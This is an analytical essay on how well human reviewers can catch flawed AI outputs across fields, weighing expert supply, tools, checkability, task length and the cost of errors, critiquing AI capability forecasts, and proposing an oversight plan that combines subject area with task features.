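The supply of experts can change the share of flawed outputs that get caught, even if every expert is equally good. Suppose that AI produces 1,000 outputs a week in each of two fields, that each output takes two hours to review, and that reviewers catch 80% of the flawed outputs they review. One field has 500 qualified people who can each spare ten hours a week, more than enough to review every output. The other has only 50 such people, who can review a quarter of the outputs. If the rest go into use without review, the overall detection rate is 80%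 in the large field and 20% in the small one. Parts of mathematics, such as the definitions of the sporadic groups, may already resemble the small field.

Tools differ just as much between fields. Programmers have compilers and automatic tests, mathematicians have Lean, and historians have nothing comparable. Fields also differ in how quickly people get feedback on their mistakes, as Bowkis and colleagues noted in comparing physics with psychology. Where feedback is slow, reviewers have fewer chances to learn which of their past judgements were wrong, so even experienced reviewers may not know how reliable they are.

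The cost of a mistake affects how accurate review has to be. Suppose that using good work brings a benefit *B* and using flawed work does harm *C*. If the flawed share of accepted work is *x*, using that work is worthwhile on average only if

$$x < \frac{B}{B+C}$$

The limit is 10% if the harm is nine times the benefit, and 1% if it is 99 times the benefit. A reviewer who leaves 2.4% of accepted work flawed would be good enough in the first case but not the second. Oversight can therefore fail in one field before another even if reviewers in both are equally accurate.

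Some direct evidence also points to a subject effect. The best result in Zubeldia and colleagues' test of AI reviewers was higher in machine learning than in astrophysics. People in FindTheFlaws named more flaws in some subjects than in others, although the gap between its two medical datasets was wider than the gap between subjects.

A defender of the rival view can reply that all of this affects oversight through features of tasks. Better tools and faster feedback make work easier to check. When experts are scarce, they have less time for each output and are more likely to miss its errors. The four factors also vary within a field. In medicine, the effects of a wrong drug dose may appear within hours, while those of a poor choice of preventive treatment may take decades. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example from AI research. People improving a model's capabilities can repeatedly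 change and test it, while people working on its safety have to rely on proxy measurements, even though both groups may have the same training and use the same computers.

The rejoinder is that a feature fixed by a field's tools is still a fact about that field. Let *w<sub>s,k</sub>* be the share of work in subject *s* that belongs to task kind *k*. If we ignore effects peculiar to particular combinations, the earlier formula gives the difference in average accuracy between subjects *s* and *r* as

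$$\bar A_s-\bar A_r=(\alpha_s-\alpha_r)+\sum_k (w_{s,k}-w_{r,k})\,\beta_k$$

The first term is the effect of the subject itself, and the sum is the effect of its mixture of tasks. In the earlier example of software and law, the first term was zero and the mixture alone produced a gap of 25 percentage points, which would affect a lawyer just as much if the subject itself had caused it.

Both sides are right about this example, but they are answering different questions. The total difference describes how well reviewers in each field do now. Splitting it into two terms helps predict what will happen when the work or the tools change. An explanation based on checkability, unlike one based on mathematics as a subject, can account for how much easier proofs became to check once AI could formalize them.

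The reply is less convincing on expert supply and the harm caused by mistakes. Making one contract easier to review does not create more lawyers, and a task's length does not show how much harm a bad result would do. Both factors depend on more than a task's length, checkability or error subtlety, so anyone comparing fields has to measure them separately. Expert supply limits how much work gets reviewed, and the potential harm determines how good the review needs to be, but neither necessarily changes how accurately a reviewer judges a given piece of work.

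### An experiment that would separate them

A crossed experiment would test every combination of subject, length, checkability and error subtlety. Four subjects and two levels of each of the other features would give 32 combinations. Reviewers would be specialists of similar standing in their own subjects, and the same AI system would produce all the work. As in the test proposed earlier, a separate group would rate how subtle the errors were.

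Twenty flawed and twenty sound outputs for each combination would require 1,280 reviews. If each long review took three hours, as careful review of the AgentHorizon recordings did, the long reviews alone would take 1,920 hours. For comparison, METR's original study of task length used 2,529 hours of human work. If detection rates were near 50%, these 1,280 reviews would measure the effect of each feature to within about 8 percentage points and the difference between two subjects to within about 11. These margins assume that every review is independent, so they would be wider if each reviewer judged several outputs.

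The researchers could then estimate the differences between subjects with and without controlling for the three features. If the differences almost vanished with the controls, subjects would matter mainly because they contain different kinds of task. If large differences remained, the subject itself, or something else that varies with it, would matter. To address the objection about tools, half the reviewers in each subject could work without their field's usual ones. If mathematicians beat lawyers only when they had Lean, their advantage would come from the tool.

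Some combinations might have no examples. If nobody could find a long history task with an easy and reliable check, we couldn't separate the effects of subject and checkability for long history tasks. That would also be useful to know, because the rejoinder would then be right about history until someone invented a new way to check such work.

Several experiments cover parts of this design.

| Experiment | Subject | Length | Checkability | Error subtlety |
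|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Several | Short | Varies with whether the judge sees the article | No separate measure |
| Elasky and colleagues | Programming and grid puzzles | Short | High in both | No separate measure |
| Carro and colleagues | Ten topics in science and technology | Short | Similar throughout | No separate measure |
| Rahman and colleagues | Software, computer use and bioinformatics | Varies, but differs by subject | No separate measure | No separate measure |
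| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics and machine learning | Whole papers | No separate measure | From subtle to blatant |

None of the five studies crosses subject with all three task features (length, checkability and subtlety of errors). Zubeldia and colleagues come closest to crossing subject with subtlety, but all their reviewers were AI systems. The most practical next step might be to give the same papers to human referees, with some errors that a quick calculation would expose and others that take judgement to find. Testing the effect of length would require giving reviewers longer work, such as a whole research project with its code and data.

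## Do forecasts made subject by subject mislead those who plan oversight?

Nobody has run that experiment, but companies and governments have to choose now which work to prepare to oversee first, because hiring specialists and building checking tools can take years. Many of the forecasts available to them rank fields by when AI will outmatch the experts.

### How forecasters rank fields

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked AI researchers when they expected AI to outperform people at various activities. Respondents expected translation first (2024), then high-school essays (2026), truck driving (2027), retail work (2031), writing a bestseller (2049) and surgery (2053).

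That list mixes single tasks with whole jobs, and respondents' answers depend heavily on which they are asked about. The same respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years, but they put the automation of all jobs 120 years away, even though jobs consist of tasks. The order is also unstable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey, which shared 32 tasks. Expected dates moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11. The shifts had a standard deviation of two years, so tasks only a few years apart could easily have changed places.

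Another method is to measure how well AI does in each field and extrapolate. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers grade AI responses to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. A response succeeded if the grader thought a manager would accept it without edits. Success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. If progress continues at the recent pace, Mertens and colleagues expect AI to succeed on 88% to 97% of such tasks by 2030, though they consider this a fast scenario.

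The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's subject-by-subject forecast starts with mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

A planner who trusts such a ranking will start with the subjects at the top, hiring the best remaining specialists and paying for tools that help them check AI work. Tools for a single subject can be worth having. The assistant for reviewing debt cases, described earlier, improved accuracy and cut review time by about a quarter. But *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* found no clear time savings on two of the legal requirements, so the tool's value varied by task even within one narrow area of law.

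All these forecasts are about when AI will do the work better than people, but people can sometimes check work that they could not have done. Patel's order of subjects may even be close to the reverse of the order in which oversight fails. Patel bases the forecast partly on AI's progress in subjects where answers are easy to check. Easy checking also helps reviewers, who can use Lean to check proofs that are too long to read. A planner who prepared for mathematics first might be strengthening oversight in the field that needs it least.

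### What an average hides

A planner could avoid that mistake by ranking fields by how well reviewers do, instead of how well AI does. But a subject's average depends on its mix of tasks, as in the earlier example of software and law, and that mix can change. Suppose that in every subject, reviewers wrongly accept 2% of flawed work that is short and checkable, and 40% of flawed work that is long and uncheckable. In one subject, 90% of the flawed work is of the short kind, so the average false acceptance rate is

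$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 5.8\%$$

In another subject, where the split is 60/40, the average is 17.2%, so the planner concludes that this second subject needs help first. If the first subject's split then moves to 50/50, its average rises to 21% and the ranking reverses, even though no reviewer has become worse.

The split of flawed work between short and long tasks can change for opposite reasons. Suppose the first subject starts with 900 short tasks, of which 10% are flawed, and 20 long ones, of which half are flawed. The AI might improve, mostly at short tasks, so that only 1% of those and 45% of the long ones are flawed. Or people might be so pleased with the AI that they give it 180 long tasks instead of 20, with the flaw rates unchanged. Either change raises the long tasks' share of flawed work from 10% to 50%, but the total number of flawed tasks falls from 100 to 18 in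 the first case and rises to 180 in the second.

| | Flawed short outputs | Flawed long outputs | False acceptance rate | Flawed outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90 | 10 | 5.8% | 5.8 |
| The AI improves, mostly at short tasks | 9 | 9 | 21% | 3.8 |
| People delegate nine times as many long tasks | 90 | 90 | 21% | 37.8 |

The subject's average is the same in both cases, but ten times as much bad work gets through in one as in the other. In the first case, the planner should probably do nothing.

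Averages can also hide a decline in reviewing. Reviewers in the second subject could get worse, accepting 3% of flawed short work and 50% of flawed long work. If the split between short and long work also moved from 60/40 to 80/20, the average share of flawed work they accept would still fall, from 17.2% to 12.4%.

Differences in task mix probably affect real rankings too. In the data from Mertens and colleagues, AI succeeded at 64.9% of tasks for healthcare practitioners and 55.6% of those in computing and mathematics. The healthcare tasks took people an average of 3.8 hours and the computing tasks 20.2 hours. Across all fields, success fell as tasks got longer, and that overall trend, applied to these averages, accounts for about half of the nine-point gap. This estimate is rough because length mattered more in some fields than in others.

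### Forecasts based on task length

Planners could forecast the length of the tasks AI can do instead of the fields it will master, but these forecasts did poorly in early 2026. On January 14, the longest measured 50% horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, was about five hours. Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of falling between 15 and 40. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours, and Cotra raised the figure in case growth had sped up. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was already about halfway to 24 hours, and it solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. By March 5, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of their 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours.

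In November, the best models could reportedly finish about a working week of work. That was above the January forecast but well short of 100 hours, although METR had changed its tasks by then.

A larger panel had a similar experience. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The survey opened on April 20, when the record was 1.5 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

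Forecasts for a single subject have failed in the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier survey that asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted that the best score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems. These misses are therefore a reason not to tie an oversight plan to any particular date, but they don't favor planning by subject over planning by task length.

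A more basic problem is that there is no single horizon to forecast. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that horizons can vary by many orders of magnitude between tasks. Using a speculative conversion of chess ratings into human thinking time, it estimated that chess computers of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days. It also reported that horizons in 2025 were far shorter for computer use than for programming, as METR also found.

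Horizons also vary widely within software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's suite. Redwood Research had expected a factor of four and now considers well over 100 plausible. On such tasks, an AI can write its own tests and keep fixing its work until it passes them, so its mistakes seldom ruin the result. In one trial, an AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two large software projects, although the code was poor. A software forecast that ignored checkability could therefore be wrong by a factor of 20 or more in task length.

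Epoch AI adds that real work often comes in bundles of connected tasks. AI has long been able to write a decent email in seconds, but replying to a job offer depends on knowing whether the person who received it wants the job. A time horizon measured on self-contained tasks leaves out that context, so it can overstate how much work people will soon hand over to AI.

### From time horizons to measured speedups

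The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, has moved away from time horizons over the past year. Much of its work concerns when an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

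The group's original model relied on METR's horizons. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that this method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how sharply horizon growth will accelerate, and the rate they assume can change the predicted date a great deal.

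They came to prefer a forecast based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The time remaining is then

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

which gives May 2028. Forecasts from horizons, uplift and company revenue all produced similar dates, and the group continued to give horizons some weight.

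By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the forecasters now expect an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their simple models use the pace of research, the uplift that staff report and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and none of them extrapolates time horizons.

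The move to measured speedups helps those planning oversight because a company that is speeding up has more AI work to check, which a benchmark cannot show. But an engineer who has stopped checking carefully will also report a large speedup, so uplift can rise when AI gets better or when review gets worse.

### The missing curve of reviewer accuracy

Neither horizons nor uplift can predict when reviewers will fail, because neither measures how often reviewers accept flawed work. That rate may vary with task length differently than the AI's success rate does.

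Suppose people always give an AI tasks half as long as its 50% horizon. With the steepness of 0.6 used earlier, about 35% of its work is flawed, whether the tasks take two hours or two hundred. If reviewers accept all the good work and users can tolerate flaws in 10% of accepted work, the false acceptance rate *f* has to satisfy

$$\frac{0.35f}{0.35f+0.65} \le 0.10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \le 0.21$$

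Suppose the AI's horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, and people give it tasks half as long as its horizon, which is 20 hours now. If reviewers start accepting more than 21% of flawed work when tasks reach 40 hours, oversight fails in less than four months. If that happens only at 160 hours, oversight fails in almost 11 months. If the long tasks come with a reliable automatic check, it may never fail. The AI's horizon is the same in all three cases, so planners cannot use it to tell which one they face.

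No one appears to have published a curve of human reviewers' accuracy against task length. More broadly, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) notes that there is little data on how often errors introduced by AI escape human review. The studies of long agent records described earlier tested AI judges and measured length in steps or tokens rather than human working time.

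Lijo's test of an AI reviewer could be a starting point. It used companies' quarterly filings, which provide exact answers, and a program scored the results. Lijo could easily extend the briefs from nine figures to 90 or 900. But 900 separate figures would be many short tasks, and planners need the curve for work whose parts depend on one another.

Mertens and colleagues plotted human graders' verdicts against task length and found that a tenfold increase in length lowered the acceptance rate by only about 6.6 percentage points from an average of 60%. The slope was a quarter as steep as in METR's data. They think the main reason for the difference may be that METR's tasks are more deterministic than ordinary office work.

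Their results show how often graders accepted the work, but nobody checked whether the graders were right. Suppose that graders accept all the good work, that 40% of short outputs are flawed and graders accept a tenth of those, and that 60% of long outputs are flawed and graders accept a third of those. The acceptance rate then falls only from 64% to 60%, but the flawed share of accepted work rises from 6% to 33%. Acceptance rates can therefore stay nearly flat while accuracy falls steeply. The researchers also told the models to answer in at most 700 words, so graders had little to read even when the task would take a person days.

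The missing curve might level off for very long work. Cotra argues that longer human projects are easier to divide. Splitting an hour of debugging among several people would not help, but a month-long project may go faster if different people build different parts. Reviewers could then treat a year of work as a series of jobs of a few weeks each, especially if agents kept more thorough records than human teams do. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

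### What planning by task feature would change

Even without the curve, planners can stop treating every output in a subject as equally demanding to review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a simple limit on review. If *V* outputs each need *L* hours of a reviewer's time, real review is possible only if *V* × *L* is no more than the total hours available, *C*. With several kinds of task, the limit becomes

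$$\sum_k V_k L_k \le C$$

Suppose a team has 200 hours of reviewers' time a week. It receives 300 short outputs that take ten minutes each to review and 15 long ones that take ten hours each, which uses up all 200 hours. If the manager divided the time equally among outputs, each would get 38 minutes, which is almost four times what a short one needs but a small fraction of what a long one needs. If the number of long outputs doubled, the team would need 350 hours, even though the total number of outputs would rise by less than 5%.

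The time a review needs depends on both task length and checkability. When long work can't be checked automatically and reviewers don't have enough time for it, they may quietly lower their standards. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

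A manager might not notice the lower standards, because caught errors are easier to count than missed ones. If reviewers catch 80 of a team's 100 flawed outputs, the manager sees 80 errors. If they later catch only 50 of 100, the manager may think the AI has improved.

Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies audit past AI-written code and analyses and record what share had defects at each level of oversight. If companies also recorded task length and checkability, and counted the flawed work that reviewers had rejected, they could plot how the share of flawed work their own reviewers catch varies with length and checkability.

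Such audits take a lot of work. Estimating a 40% false acceptance rate to within ten percentage points takes about 92 flawed outputs. If half of the long outputs are flawed, auditors would have to check about 184 to find that many. At ten hours per audit, that is about 1,840 hours, nearly a year of one person's work. Chan and colleagues rate these retrospective audits as the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. Planting errors in sound work would halve the number of outputs needed, though with the drawbacks described earlier. It makes sense to focus the audits on long work that is hard to check, because a few automatic tests can cover much of the rest.

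Planners can also limit what they delegate. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies keep permission lists, which record the actions AI systems may take and how much human approval each one needs. A list based on task features could let an agent work for a week on code with reliable tests, but require a person to approve each stage of a research project without such tests. Many organizations already set crude limits on task length. In the study of 86 deployed systems cited by *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. As agents improve, companies will be tempted to raise the step limit for every task, including those that reviewers are least able to check.

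### Why planners still need subjects

Rules based on task length may not carry over from one field to another. Mertens and colleagues found that AI success fell clearly with task length in computing and mathematics, but hardly at all for healthcare practitioners. The difference is larger than chance would easily explain, and they conclude that the relationship does not carry over between fields. Their estimates for some fields are too imprecise to add much. The estimate for law, for example, is consistent with no effect of length or with one as large as the overall average. If reviewers' accuracy varies in the same way, a company that finds its programmers can check 20-hour tasks should not assume that its nurses can.

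Some dangers also depend on subject area, regardless of how accurate reviewers are. Developers' safety frameworks and regulators group the gravest risks by type of harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Correct instructions for making a dangerous virus are worse than flawed ones, so reviewers have to judge how the instructions could be misused as well as whether they are right. That takes a biologist, even when the instructions are short and easy to check. Organizing these safeguards by harm is sensible, and ranking tasks by length would be a poor substitute.

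A category of harm is too broad a basis for deciding how to check the work within it. An AI that helps defend against disease might look up a gene sequence, which a reviewer can check against a database in seconds. It might also plan a year-long research program, and nobody can confirm in advance that the plan will work. A safety framework would put both tasks under biology, though they need very different review.

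### A plan that uses both

An oversight plan can use both subject areas and task features, but for different decisions. Planners can judge from the subject how much flawed work users can tolerate, who is qualified to review it and which outputs would be dangerous even if correct. They can use task features to decide how much review time each task gets, where to run audits and which tasks to keep away from AI.

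Suppose a company uses AI for internal websites, where it can tolerate flaws in 10% of accepted work, and for drug dosing, where it can tolerate only 1%. If 20% of the AI's work is flawed and reviewers accept all the good work, the false acceptance rate can be as high as 44% for websites but only 4% for dosing. The company's audits find the same false acceptance rates as in the earlier example, 2% for short, checkable work and 40% for long, uncheckable work.

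| Kind of task | Websites (at most 44%) | Drug dosing (at most 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Short and checkable (reviewers accept 2% of flawed work) | Delegate, with automatic tests | Delegate, with a pharmacist's review |
| Long and uncheckable (reviewers accept 40% of flawed work) | Delegate only if the AI's error rate stays low | Do not delegate |

Long website work passes narrowly, and probably only because the example assumes that AI makes no more mistakes on long tasks than on short ones. If 35% of the long work were flawed, the limit would drop to 21% and the company should stop delegating long website work too. Giving all of "software" or "medicine" a single grade would hide this difference between short and long tasks. But if planners applied one rule to all long tasks, they would ignore the subjects' different tolerances, and might either block harmless website projects or allow dangerous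 dosing advice.

The company also needs to decide when to change the plan. Because forecasts have been so inaccurate, basing that decision on a measured result would be safer than setting a date. For example, the company could stop delegating long website projects as soon as audits found flaws in more than 10% of the accepted work.

Forecasts would still be useful for preparations that take a long time, such as training pharmacists to review AI work. For these, the company needs to predict which kinds of task its staff will hand to AI in each subject over the next year or two. Its records of the tasks they delegate now, sorted by length and checkability, are probably a better guide than a ranking of professions.
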